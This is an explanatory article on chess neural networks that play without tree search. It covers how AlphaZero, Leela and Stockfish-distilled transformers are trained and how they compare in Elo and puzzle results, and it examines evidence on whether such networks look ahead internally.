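# Chess Networks That Play Without Search, and the Evidence That They Look Ahead Internally

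## What does it mean to play chess without search?

Chess programs have relied on search since the field began. A program generates sequences of moves from the current position, scores the positions at the end of them, and plays the move that leads to the best score assuming good replies. In recent years researchers have also trained neural networks (mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers, fitted to examples) that choose a move with almost none of this. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) gives a deliberately cautious estimate that the strongest of them play at the level of a human master. Chess at that level seems to require calculating several moves ahead, so either these networks manage without calculation or they do some of it internally.

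### Game trees and minimax

Search works on a game tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and the opponent's replies branch off from there. One move by one side is a ply, so a tree three plies deep covers a move by White, a reply by Black and White's next move.

Suppose White can either take a pawn or bring the king to safety. Black has two possible replies to each move, and White then has two possible moves after each reply. A scoring rule rates each of the eight final positions in pawns, with positive scores good for White.

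| White's move (1st ply) | Black's reply (2nd ply) | Scores of White's two next moves (3rd ply) | Better for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the pawn | Defend | +3, +1 | +3 |
| Take the pawn | Counterattack | −4, −2 | −2 |
| King to safety | Defend | +1, 0 | +1 |
| King to safety | Counterattack | +2, −5 | +2 |

Minimax works from the ends of the tree back to the root. White moves on the third ply, so each of Black's replies is worth the higher of its two scores, shown in the last column. Black moves on the second ply and picks the lower of these values, which is −2 if White took the pawn and +1 if White moved the king. White therefore moves the king, whereas a program that stopped after one ply and counted pieces would have taken the pawn. The line of best play for both sides (king to safety, defend, and the move that scores +1) is called the principal variation.

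*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) set out this procedure for a computer and showed why no machine could follow it to the end of the game. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move and a reply give roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives about 10^120 variations. A program therefore has to stop early and estimate how good the position is. Shannon's example formula counted a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small corrections for weak pawns and the number of available moves. Such a formula is misleading in the middle of an exchange, when one side may be a queen ahead only until the opponent recaptures, so Shannon wanted programs to follow captures until the position settled down.

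Modern engines of this type also use alpha-beta pruning. In the example, a program that has already found the king move to be worth +1 can abandon the pawn capture as soon as it finds the counterattack worth −2, because Black's other reply cannot raise the capture's value. Stockfish, the best-known engine that uses this method, examined 70 million positions a second in 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, beat Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions a second.

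AlphaZero needed to examine so few positions because Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows the tree selectively, using two outputs of a neural network. The policy gives each legal move a probability, and the value estimates the result of the game from a position. (Researchers call these the policy network and the value network even when the two share most of their layers.) Each round of the search starts at the root and, at every position, follows the move with the highest Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n). Q is the average value found so far beneath the move, P is its policy probability, N counts the visits to the position, n counts the visits to the move, and c is a constant. The second term favours probable moves with few visits and shrinks as a move's visits accumulate. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to the averages along the path,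 switching to the other player's point of view at each ply. At the end, the program plays the move with the most visits. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives an example much like the table above: the policy at first favours a move that wins a pawn, the search finds a dangerous reply, the average for that move falls, and the visits shift to a safer one.

### Choosing a move without a tree

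A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. The amount of computation it takes depends on the network's design and hardly at all on the position, so an obvious recapture gets as much as a deep combination. A searchless program chooses its move with one forward pass, or with one for each legal move.

With a policy network, the program runs the network once and plays the move with the highest probability. With a value network, it scores every legal move once and plays the best. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built both kinds of player in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, including two versions of the value player. In one, the network takes the current position s and a candidate move a and estimates the chance of winning, Q(s, a), and the program plays the move with the highest Q. In the other, the network estimates the value V, for the opponent, of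 the position after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the lowest V.

Scoring every move takes about thirty passes through the network in a typical position. Ruoss and colleagues' training data contain 15.3 billion move values for about 530 million positions, an average of 29 per position. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) assumes a more conservative 20, which raises the computation for its largest network from 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move to 152 billion.

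Scoring every move could itself be called a search one ply deep, and Shannon described this strategy as the simplest member of the minimax family. The label "searchless" is still reasonable, because no program examines the opponent's replies and the evaluation alone must account for them. In the invented example, a network that correctly scores the pawn capture at −2 must somehow have taken the counterattack into account. The policy player is a clearer case for studying what happens inside a network, though, because nothing outside the network compares the moves. Miłosz and colleagues also count as near-searchless some methods that replace tree search with a fixed, shallow decoding procedure, and these are closer to search.

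A network that plays without search can still have learned from data that search produced. AlphaZero's training pushes the policy towards the move probabilities that MCTS produces. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish 16 search for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in their data, which would take about 8,864 days if done in sequence. Monroe and colleagues trained on games that Leela Chess Zero ("Leela"), an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, had played against itself with a search of 600 positions per move. Training one network to reproduce the outputs of a stronger or slower system is called distillation, and Miłosz and colleagues describe every earlier network in this line of work as a product of it. Strong searchless play is therefore evidence that a fixed computation can hold much of what a search finds, but not that this knowledge could have been obtained without search.

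### Ratings and puzzles

Two measures of strength recur in this research. The first is the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference d between two players predicts the expected score E of the higher-rated one, with a draw counting as half a point:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 200 rating points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, so E is 1/1.32, or 0.76. The stronger player should score about 76 points in 100 games. The International Chess Federation's conversion table (FIDE, 2023) also gives 0.76 for a 200-point lead, but it gives 0.92 for a 400-point lead, where the formula gives 0.91.

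Only the difference between two players' ratings is used to predict their results. Adding 500 points to everyone in a group would leave every prediction unchanged, so a rating from one group of players is a poor guide to a rating from another. For example, Ruoss and colleagues' largest network was rated 2895 against humans on the chess site Lichess and 2299 against bots on the same site.

Ratings within one group can show how much search adds. Braun tested a small network, with 6.3 million adjustable numbers, against Stockfish 13 at fixed search limits. The network rated 1,658 when it played its policy's top move, 2,456 with 100 rounds of MCTS per move, and 3,251 with 100,000 rounds, which take an estimated five seconds or less. By the rating formula, the version without search would score about one point in ten thousand games against the version with 100,000 rounds. That score is an extrapolation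 and may not be exact, but the raw policy is clearly a far weaker player than the same network with tree search.

The second measure is the share of puzzles solved. Lichess publishes a collection of puzzles (6,057,356 as of July 2026) drawn from 600 million analysed games and checked with Stockfish. Each of the solver's turns has only one correct move, and any other makes the position considerably worse. The exception is checkmate in one, where any mating move counts. Each attempt is treated as a rated game between the user and the puzzle, using a rating system related to Elo, so hard puzzles end up with high ratings.

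An easy puzzle, rated 998, begins after Black has moved the king to c7. White's bishop moves from e1 to a5, giving check and uncovering an attack by the rook on f1 against Black's rook on d1. Black blocks the check with a pawn, and White's rook takes the rook. The solution is three plies long. Lichess counts only the solver's moves, so its *Puzzle Themes* page lists this length as "short", with two moves to win. A "long" puzzle has three moves, or five plies. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses "move" for a single ply. Its "3rd move" is the third ply, the player's next move after the opponent's reply, which in this puzzle would be the rook capture.

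Ruoss and colleagues count a puzzle as solved only if the network finds the whole sequence of moves. This standard is demanding, but it does not require the network to foresee the whole sequence at the start. The program gives the network the new position at each of its turns, so a five-ply solution takes three separate correct choices. Foresight would usually help most with the first, particularly if that move gives up a piece.

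### Inside a chess transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers called a vector. Leela's network treats the 64 squares of the board as its tokens. In the version that Jenner and colleagues studied, each square's vector has 768 numbers, which initially encode the piece on the square and some general facts such as castling rights.

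The 64 vectors then pass through 15 layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them, and the running total passed from layer to layer is called the residual stream. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. A head calculates a weight for every ordered pair of squares, 4,096 in all, and each square takes in information from the others in proportion to these weights. Monroe and colleagues give an example from their own network, in which the strongest attention from a white rook on c1 goes to a pinned black knight on c5. Between rounds of attention, a small sub-network processes each square separately.

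After the last layer, the policy output scores every pair of starting and destination squares, using only the final vectors of those two squares. It discards the illegal moves and turns the remaining scores into probabilities. A value output also uses the final vectors to estimate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The network of Ruoss and colleagues instead reads the position as a string of 77 characters, in a standard text notation for chess positions. Using squares as tokens makes a network easier to study, because a researcher can ask what information the vector for h4 contains, or which squares pass information to it.

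The design also limits what the network can compute internally. MCTS runs its rounds largely in sequence, and the choice in each round depends on the results of earlier ones. A network with fifteen layers has only fifteen sequential steps, however difficult the position. It can do a lot in parallel within each step, so it might follow a few lines of play at once, but it can't run the kind of long sequential search that improved Braun's network by almost 1,600 points.

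### Heuristic, look-ahead and internal search

Jenner and colleagues use a puzzle in which White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A network that plays the knight move in one pass could have arrived at it in at least three ways.

The network could have used a heuristic, a rule that picks a move from features of the current position without representing what comes later. "Attack two pieces at once with a knight," for example, requires only the geometry of the board. Heuristics can also be much richer. Shannon credited chess masters with knowing hundreds or perhaps thousands of stock situations and manoeuvres, including typical knight and bishop sacrifices, and a large network has room for a great many. On this account, the network would have chosen its move because the arrangement of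 pieces around the black king resembles training positions in which a knight sacrifice won.

Look-ahead means using a representation of possible future moves to choose the present one. Here the network would represent, somewhere in its residual stream, that the rook can go to h4 two plies later, and the high probability of the knight move would depend on that information. A network might encode the rook move without using it, so researchers combine probes, small classifiers that read information out of a network, with activation patching, which alters the information and measures the effect on the output.

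Internal search is look-ahead that compares several lines of play. The network would represent the knight sacrifice and the moves that follow it, do the same for at least one other first move, and choose the sacrifice because its line ends better. Jenner and colleagues use the word "search" only for this kind of comparison, and they did not test for it.

A single network may well use heuristics in quiet positions and look-ahead in sharp ones, and Jenner and colleagues expect Leela's network to do this. Ratings and puzzle scores cannot distinguish between the three ways of choosing a move, since all three would lead to the same move, knight to g6.

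## How strong are AlphaZero's and Leela's networks with search switched off?

AlphaZero's and Leela's networks are designed to guide a tree search, but they also play well without one because search shaped them during training. *Learning to Play* (2026) distinguishes using search to produce training examples from using it to choose moves after training, and switching search off removes only the second use.

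### How training moves search results into the network

DeepMind introduced the method with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that preceded AlphaZero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), describe a loop that starts from a network with random numbers and repeats these steps:

1. The program plays games against itself and runs MCTS with the current network in every position.
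2. It converts the visits at the root into probabilities π, with each move's share proportional to N^(1/τ). N is the move's visit count, and a lower τ favours the most visited move more strongly. The program draws its move from these probabilities.
3. When the game ends, the program labels every position in it with the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
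4. Training adjusts the network so that its policy p comes closer to π and its value v comes closer to z. The new network then guides the search in the next batch of games.

The quantity that training reduces is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second, summed over the moves a, penalises a policy that gives little probability to moves the search visited often. The third keeps the network's adjustable numbers θ small, so that it doesn't fit the training games too closely.

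In the invented position from the previous section, winning a pawn runs into a counterattack. If we add a third legal move, the policy might give 0.6 to the capture, 0.2 to the king move and 0.2 to the third move. A search of 800 visits finds the counterattack and ends with 80 visits to the capture, 640 to the king move and 80 to the third move. The target is therefore 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The policy term starts at 1.50 and would fall to its minimum of 0.64 if the policy matched the target.

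The network receives the position and some of its history, but not the search tree. To reduce the penalty across millions of positions, it has to predict from the board which move a search would settle on. The next search then starts with most of its visits on the king move and can use them to examine what happens further down that line. The results of that search become the next training targets, so the policy gradually learns to predict the results of searches that were themselves guided by earlier searches. The value improves in a similar way, because it is trained on the results of games in which both sides searched. During play, anything the network cannot compute in one forward pass is left to the search.

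The training loop depends on the search sometimes favoring a different move from the policy. Braun points out that searches that use little compute and mostly repeat the network's top move yield many positions but little new information. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Leela also adds random noise to the policy's probabilities at the root in training games, but not in competitive play. Without noise in training, a good move with a very low policy probability might never get enough visits for the search to identify it as good.

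Visit counts are an imperfect training target for a network that will play without search. The selection formula makes the search keep revisiting any move with a reasonable policy probability, even after another move looks better, so the target often spreads over several moves. Miłosz and colleagues call visit counts a noisy proxy for the move most likely to win in searchless play.

Leela's developers trained its recent networks on stored games that an earlier network had played with search, which avoids the part of the self-play loop that takes the most computation. In initial experiments, Monroe and colleagues found that networks trained on games from convolutional networks were almost exactly as strong as those trained on games from transformers. They conclude that the strength of the searching player matters far more than the design of its network.

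### AlphaGo Zero's raw network

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how much of AlphaGo Zero's strength remained without search. They trained a larger network for about 40 days on 29 million self-play games and entered it in a tournament of Go programs, where it always played the move it gave the highest probability. It reached a rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full AlphaGo Zero, which searched for five seconds per move.

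A gap of 2,130 points is very large, but the raw network was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. AlphaGo Fan was rated 3,144 and searched on 176 graphics processors. After two years of development, the new network therefore played nearly as well with a single forward pass per move as the older networks did with a large search.

These are Go ratings within one group of programs, so their level can't be used to infer chess ratings. The amount of search was also large. In an earlier run with a smaller network, 1,600 simulations (rounds of MCTS) took about 0.4 seconds, so five seconds would have allowed many thousands.

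### The chess ratings

Ruoss and colleagues compared chess networks with and without search in a tournament of 11 players, with 400 games between each pair, started from standard openings for variety. They set the rating scale by fixing their own largest network, a transformer with 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers), at its Lichess rating of 2299 against bots. They entered AlphaZero and Leela in three forms each.

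| Network | Choice of move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy | 1777 ± 25 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Value | 1992 ± 19 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 ± 16 | 95.6% |
| Leela (T82) | Policy | 2292 ± 16 | 88.6% |
| Leela (T82) | Value | 2418 ± 16 | 95.9% |
| Leela (T82) | 400 simulations | 2858 ± 20 | 99.6% |

Without search, Leela's policy is 566 Elo points below the same network with 400 simulations. Its expected score against that version is 1 / (1 + 10^(566/400)), or 0.037, about four points in 100 games. AlphaZero's policy is 693 Elo points below its searching version and should score about two points in 100 games. Four hundred simulations is a small search for such programs, so neither gap shows the full benefit of search.

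A better network can partly make up for the lack of search. Leela's policy should score about 26 points in 100 against AlphaZero with 400 simulations, and Leela's value player solved slightly more of the puzzles than AlphaZero did with search. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training methods, because Leela's network has 109 million parameters to AlphaZero's 27.6 million and the two learned from different games.

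The differences between these ratings are more reliable than the ratings themselves. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) quote ratings of 1620 for AlphaZero's policy player and 1853 for its value player, which they credit to Ruoss and colleagues, presumably from an earlier version of that paper. Both are about 150 points lower than the current figures, although the 270-million-parameter network is at 2299 in both sets. The difference between policy and value is similar, at 233 points in the quoted figures and 215 in the current ones. Ratings can change much more against a different group of opponents. Jenner and colleagues mention a Lichess bot that used only a Leela policy, from a slightly smaller network than T82, and was rated over 2600.

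### Why value play beats policy play

The value player beat the policy player with both networks, by 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. The value player has an easier task because it makes each move before the network evaluates the position, so any new check or attack is already on the board. The policy has to account for the consequences of a knight sacrifice, for example, while the knight is still on its original square. The training targets may also favour value play, since the value output learns from game results and the policy learns from visit counts that spread over several moves. None of these tournaments tested the two explanations separately.

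The value player needs roughly 20 to 30 times as many forward passes as a player that uses one per move, because it spends a pass on every legal move, including obvious blunders. It never looks at a reply. Tree search makes better use of extra passes, because MCTS spends few or no passes on most of the blunders and follows the serious candidates several plies deep. For Leela, going from one pass to about 30 adds 126 points, and going from 30 to about 400 adds another 440.

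### From convolutions to transformers

AlphaZero used a convolutional network, in which each layer updates a square using information from the squares next to it. This suits Go, where much of the fighting is local. In chess, though, a bishop on a1 can attack a rook on h8, and information about the rook needs at least seven layers to reach a1. *Transformer Progress*, by the Leela Chess Zero project (Lc0), reports that the project's convolutional networks had long failed to recognise ideas involving distant squares, such as several pieces lined up behind one another. In a transformer, attention can connect a1 and h8 in a single layer.

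The first transformer in Lc0's main series, BT1, was only 13 points stronger than the best convolutional network, T78, when both played their policy's top move, but it used less than half the parameters and computation. BT2 was 123 points stronger than T78, BT3 was 179 stronger, and BT4, which Lc0 completed in February 2024, was 270 stronger. BT4 has 191 million parameters, close to T78's 195 million, and needs about 40 per cent less computation per position.

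T82, the Leela network in the tournament above, was a transformer. Ruoss and colleagues call it "a convolutional network with 768 filters, 15 blocks", but note that its exact architecture was unpublished when they wrote. Jenner and colleagues, who worked directly with the network's internals, document it as the 15-layer transformer described in the previous section. The confusion may come from Lc0's *Best Networks* download page, which lists T82's size under "Filters" and "Blocks", terms that usually describe convolutional networks. T82's rating of 2292 therefore doesn't show how well a convolutional network plays without search.

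### Geometric Attention Bias

An attention head scores each pair of squares by comparing a query vector from the receiving square with a key vector from the sending square. This comparison alone does not account for where the squares are, so a transformer needs an additional encoding of position. Language models often weaken the connection between words that are far apart, but this would be a poor rule in chess, where opposite corners lie on the same diagonal.

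Monroe and colleagues call their solution Geometric Attention Bias (GAB), and Leela's developers call it smolgen. It adds a second term to the score that square i gives to square j:

score(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d + b(i, j)

Here q and k are the query and key vectors, d is their length, and b is a bias that depends on the whole position. According to Lc0, the network computes b by first reducing each square's vector to 32 numbers, then joining the 64 results and compressing them into a summary of 256 numbers. From this summary it calculates 256 weights for each head, one for each of 256 learned templates. Each template holds one number for every ordered pair of squares. The weighted sum of the templates is the bias for that head, and all layers share the same templates.

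For example, a template might raise the scores of squares a rook's move apart. Because the mixture depends on the board, a head can use long-range connections in an open position and reduce them when pawns block the lines. In one of BT4's late layers, a head's bias covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mostly king moves in the endgame. In the earlier example of the rook on c1, the query-key term highlights important pieces, the bias highlights squares a rook's move away, and their sum picks out the pinned knight.

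To measure what GAB contributes, Monroe and colleagues trained small networks that differed mainly in how they encoded the positions of squares. The baseline, with 3.7 million parameters, added a learned vector to each square. Giving it a fixed bias for each horizontal and vertical distance raised its rating by 40 points. A GAB network with 4 million parameters was rated 83 points above the baseline and solved 64.2 per cent of the puzzles, compared with the baseline's 61.0. A smaller GAB network, with 2.5 million parameters, matched the baseline's strength with about 60 per cent of the computation. These networks are much smaller than BT4, so the experiment does not establish how large the benefit is at BT4's size. But Monroe and Chalmers had found a similar pattern with a different encoding, which improved their six-million-parameter network's prediction of the search's moves by 1.8 percentage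 points, slightly more than they would expect from doubling the network's size.

### How the policy output scores a move

The policy output scores moves with the same kind of comparison that attention uses. From each square's final vector, the network computes two more vectors, one for the square as a move's starting point and one for the square as its destination. The score for moving a pawn from e2 to e4 is the dot product of e2's starting vector and e4's destination vector, divided by a constant.

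Castling counts as a king move of two squares, and an en passant capture as an ordinary diagonal pawn move. When a pawn reaches the last rank, its start and destination squares don't determine which piece it becomes, so the network adds a separate adjustment for each of queen, rook, bishop and knight.

With this design, everything relevant to a move must reach its starting or destination square by the last layer. If a sacrifice works because of a rook on the far side of the board, attention has to bring that information to one of those two squares.

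### Results for the full-size network

Monroe and colleagues call their largest playing network Leela-CF. Miłosz and colleagues identify it as the released BT4, because the two match in every reported dimension and in puzzle accuracy. Monroe and colleagues entered it in a tournament, with 200 games per pair, against a convolutional Leela network of about the same size (Leela-CNN) and Ruoss and colleagues' transformers. They again fixed the 270-million-parameter transformer's rating at 2299.

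| Player | Rating | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF, policy | 2374 ± 37 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Leela-CF, value | 2466 ± 36 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Leela-CNN, policy | 2096 ± 40 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Leela-CNN, value | 2168 ± 36 | 92.5% | 249 billion |
| 270-million-parameter transformer, value | 2299 ± 36 | 94.2% | 427 billion |

The two Leela policies are 278 points apart, close to Lc0's own figure of 270 for BT4 over T78. Leela-CF's policy rated 75 points above the 270-million-parameter transformer with less than a fiftieth of the computation, but that gap is small relative to the margins of error, and the transformer solved slightly more puzzles than Leela-CF's policy.

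Monroe and colleagues then put Leela-CF and Leela-CNN into the complete Leela engine and had the two versions play each other in 2,000 games at each of three time limits. Leela-CF was 112 Elo points stronger at the shortest limit, 111 at the middle one and 105 at the longest, each with a margin of error of 7 points. At the shortest limit it won 846 games, lost 223 and drew 931. For comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 Elo points in the 14 months of development between versions 16 and 17.

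The advantage of about 110 points in the full engine is much smaller than the 278-point gap between the raw policies. The two figures come from different sets of opponents, so their ratio isn't exact, but the gap should narrow if search corrects many of the weaker network's mistakes. The smaller gap also means a rating without search is a poor predictor of how much a new network will improve the engine.

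Versions of Leela with these transformers won the Top Chess Engine Championship's Cup 11, a knockout event, by beating Stockfish in the final. They also won the championship's Swiss 6 and Swiss 7 tournaments. In its longer head-to-head finals, Lc0 reports that Leela lost 19 pairs of games to Stockfish and won 2 in season 23, then lost 9 and won 5 in seasons 24 and 25.

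## Can a network learn to play well by imitating a search engine's verdicts?

Leela's networks learn from searches that earlier networks helped to guide. A more direct method is to record an existing engine's evaluations of a very large number of positions and train a network to predict them. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) did this with Stockfish 16 in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, later retitled *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. "Amortized" refers to doing the search once, for training, instead of at every move. The networks play no games during training, so their strength depends entirely on how well they predict Stockfish's evaluations.

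### ChessBench

The positions come from 10 million Lichess games played in February 2023, mostly between humans. Ruoss and colleagues extracted every position, removed the duplicates, and had Stockfish evaluate each position and each legal move in it, with 50 milliseconds per evaluation. They released the result as ChessBench, which contains about 530 million position values and 15.3 billion move values. The move values alone take up 1.2 terabytes.

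The players varied widely in strength, but this matters little because their games only supply positions, and the networks never learn to predict the players' moves. Stockfish evaluates every legal move in each position, including moves no sensible player would consider, so the data contain far more bad moves than good ones.

Removing duplicate positions mattered, since the same early positions and popular openings recur often in ordinary play. When Ruoss and colleagues trained a small network on positions at their natural frequency, it solved 49.9 per cent of a set of puzzles, compared with 83.3 per cent when the same network was trained on each position equally often. They suspect the greater variety of positions explains the difference.

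Stockfish's evaluations can be wrong when it has only 50 milliseconds per move, but giving it more time did not clearly improve the network trained on them. With limits of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 seconds per move, the small network solved 84.0, 85.4, 84.3 and 83.3 per cent of the puzzles, respectively. The small network's capacity probably limited its performance more than the quality of Stockfish's evaluations did.

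### From a score to a set of bins

Stockfish gives its evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues convert a score of c centipawns to a win percentage with a formula that Lichess uses:

win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 · c))

A lead of one pawn converts to a 59 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of three pawns to 75 per cent. Each extra pawn adds less than the one before it, with the first adding nine percentage points and the tenth only one.

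They then divide the range from 0 to 100 per cent into 128 equal bins, each about 0.78 percentage points wide. The network gives each bin a probability instead of outputting a single number, much as a language model does for each possible next token. Training raises the probability of the correct bin.

The top bin covers every advantage above about 13 pawns and every forced checkmate, because the training data score a forced mate of any length as 100 per cent. A mate in three and a mate in five therefore get the same score, so the network can switch between winning plans without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top moves in some of these positions.

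Plain classification treats a prediction one bin away from the right answer as no better than a prediction 100 bins away. The later version of the paper fixes this with a smoothed target called HL-Gauss. It places a bell curve around Stockfish's value and gives each bin the share of the curve that falls inside it. The training loss for one move is then

−Σ t(k) log P(k)

where t(k) is bin k's share of the target and P(k) is the network's probability for that bin. The curve has a standard deviation of 0.75/K, where K is the number of bins, or three-quarters of a bin. If Stockfish's value lies in the middle of a bin, that bin gets about 50 per cent of the target, its two neighbours get 23 per cent each, and the next bins out get about 2 per cent each. (Ruoss and colleagues print 0.75/K as roughly 0.05, but for 128 bins it is 0.006, so the printed figure is presumably a slip.)

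Smoothing made only a small difference in Ruoss and colleagues' own test. The small network solved 82.0 per cent of the puzzles with HL-Gauss, 80.6 per cent with unsmoothed bins, and 80.8 per cent when it predicted a single number instead. The test used 1,000 puzzles, so each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, and the three methods are hard to tell apart. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) compared smoothed and unsmoothed bins at all three of Ruoss and colleagues' network sizes. With unsmoothed bins, the largest network solved more puzzles than AlphaZero did without search. With smoothing, it matched AlphaZero running 400 simulations.

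### Three things to predict

Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on three different targets, each of which leads to a different way of choosing a move.

- **Action value.** The network receives a position s and a legal move a, and predicts the bin of Stockfish's value for that move, Q(s, a). The player chooses the legal move with the highest expected value, Σ z(k) P(k | s, a), where z(k) is the win percentage that bin k stands for.
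- **State value.** The network receives only a position and predicts the bin of Stockfish's value V(s) for the side to move. The player chooses the move that leads to the lowest expected value for the opponent.
- **Best move.** The network receives a position and gives a probability to each of the 1,968 moves that are possible anywhere in chess. The target is the move with the highest Q(s, a), and the loss is −log P(best move | s). The player chooses the most probable legal move after a single pass. Researchers call this behavioural cloning.

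To see how the action-value player turns bins into a move, take the invented position in which White can win a pawn, move the king to safety or play some third move. Suppose the network has only five bins, centred on 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, and gives these probabilities:

| Move | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the pawn | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 46.0% |
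| King to safety | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 60.6% |
| Third move | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 48.0% |

The expected value of the capture is 0.35 × 10 + 0.20 × 30 + 0.05 × 50 + 0.10 × 70 + 0.30 × 90, or 46.0 per cent. Most of the probability is at the two ends of the range, as it might be if the network had detected both the extra pawn and the danger of a counterattack but not determined which matters more. A search would settle this by playing out the counterattack, but the searchless player can only average over the uncertainty. It moves the king because that move's expected value, 60.6 per cent, is the highest in the last column.

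A state-value network that exactly matched these estimates would rate the three resulting positions at 54.0, 39.4 and 52.0 per cent for Black. The player would again move the king, because that leaves Black with the lowest rating. A best-move network might instead give the three moves probabilities of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10.

The targets differ in how much information they contain. If Stockfish rates the king move at 62 per cent, the action-value network learns that number, and it learns separate ratings for the other two moves. The best-move network learns only that the king move came first, not whether the capture was almost as good or lost the game. But it does learn the rules of chess. When Ruoss and colleagues let it choose from all 1,968 moves, its top choice was legal in at least 99.5 per cent of positions. The action-value network's top choice was legal in 10.5 per cent of puzzle positions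 and almost never in ordinary ones, because its training data contain no illegal moves and its outputs for them are arbitrary. This doesn't affect its play, since the program only uses it to rate legal moves.

### How close the networks came to Stockfish

The main networks all predict action values. The smallest has 9 million parameters, with 8 layers and vectors of 256 numbers. The middle one has 136 million parameters, with 8 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. The largest has 270 million parameters and 16 layers. Each trained for 10 million steps on batches of 4,096 move values, enough to go through the data 2.67 times.

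These are the results from the first version of the paper, whose networks learned from unsmoothed bins:

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved | Same top move as Stockfish | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 2007 ± 15 | 85.5% | 64.2% | 0.269 |
| 136 million parameters | 2224 ± 14 | 92.1% | 68.5% | 0.295 |
| 270 million parameters | 2299 ± 14 | 93.5% | 69.4% | 0.300 |
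| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | 2706 ± 20 | 99.1% | 100% | 1.000 |

Monroe and colleagues later tested the final versions of the three networks on the same puzzles and got similar scores of 86.2, 92.7 and 94.2 per cent. In their tournament, the two smaller networks had ratings of 2044 and 2257 on the same scale.

The largest network is 407 Elo points below its teacher, so it should score about nine points in 100 games against it. It also fails about seven times as many puzzles as its teacher. It still plays very strongly for a program that examines no replies. But the imitation is incomplete, and Ruoss and colleagues say they do not know whether larger networks alone would close the gap.

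The last two columns directly measure how closely the network imitates Stockfish. The network chooses Stockfish's top move in 69.4 per cent of positions. This understates how often it plays well, because many positions have several moves of nearly equal value. The rank correlation, Kendall's τ, compares how the network and Stockfish order the legal moves. It is the share of pairs of moves they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.300 means they agree on 65 per cent of pairs. The network is much better at finding a good move than at ranking the bad ones, but it only needs to find good moves to play well.

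### Size, data and depth

Larger networks did better on every measure when they had enough data. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million games. With 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, meaning their predictions kept improving on the training positions but got worse on new ones. With 100,000 games or more, they did not overfit, and accuracy rose with both network size and the amount of data.

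Very small data sets produce weak players. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained action-value networks of 7 million parameters as a baseline for a different method. One trained on 10,000 games solved 12.7 per cent of Ruoss and colleagues' puzzles, and one trained on 100,000 games solved 24.3 per cent. The 9-million-parameter network trained on 10 million games solved 85.5 per cent. Data probably explains much of this difference, but not all of it, because the designs and training schedules also differ.

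More data eventually helps a small network very little. Ruoss and colleagues ran most of their smaller experiments with 9 million parameters and 1 million games, and the action-value network in those experiments solved 83.3 per cent of 1,000 puzzles. A network of the same size, trained for much longer on ten times as many games, solved only 85.5 per cent of a larger set of 10,000 puzzles.

A network's depth, or number of layers, limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. If a network imitates a search partly by working through moves one after another, extra layers should help more than extra width. To test this, Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers and adjusted the width to keep the parameter count constant.

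| Layers | Puzzles solved | Same top move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

They conclude that performance improves with depth and levels off at around 16 layers. The results support this only loosely. Networks with eight or more layers did far better than those with two or four, but the four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one, which suggests that at least one of those two trained badly. The differences between 8, 16 and 32 layers are within the margin of error. Even a consistent improvement with depth would not show that the network calculates moves in sequence, because deeper networks are also better at recognising complicated patterns.

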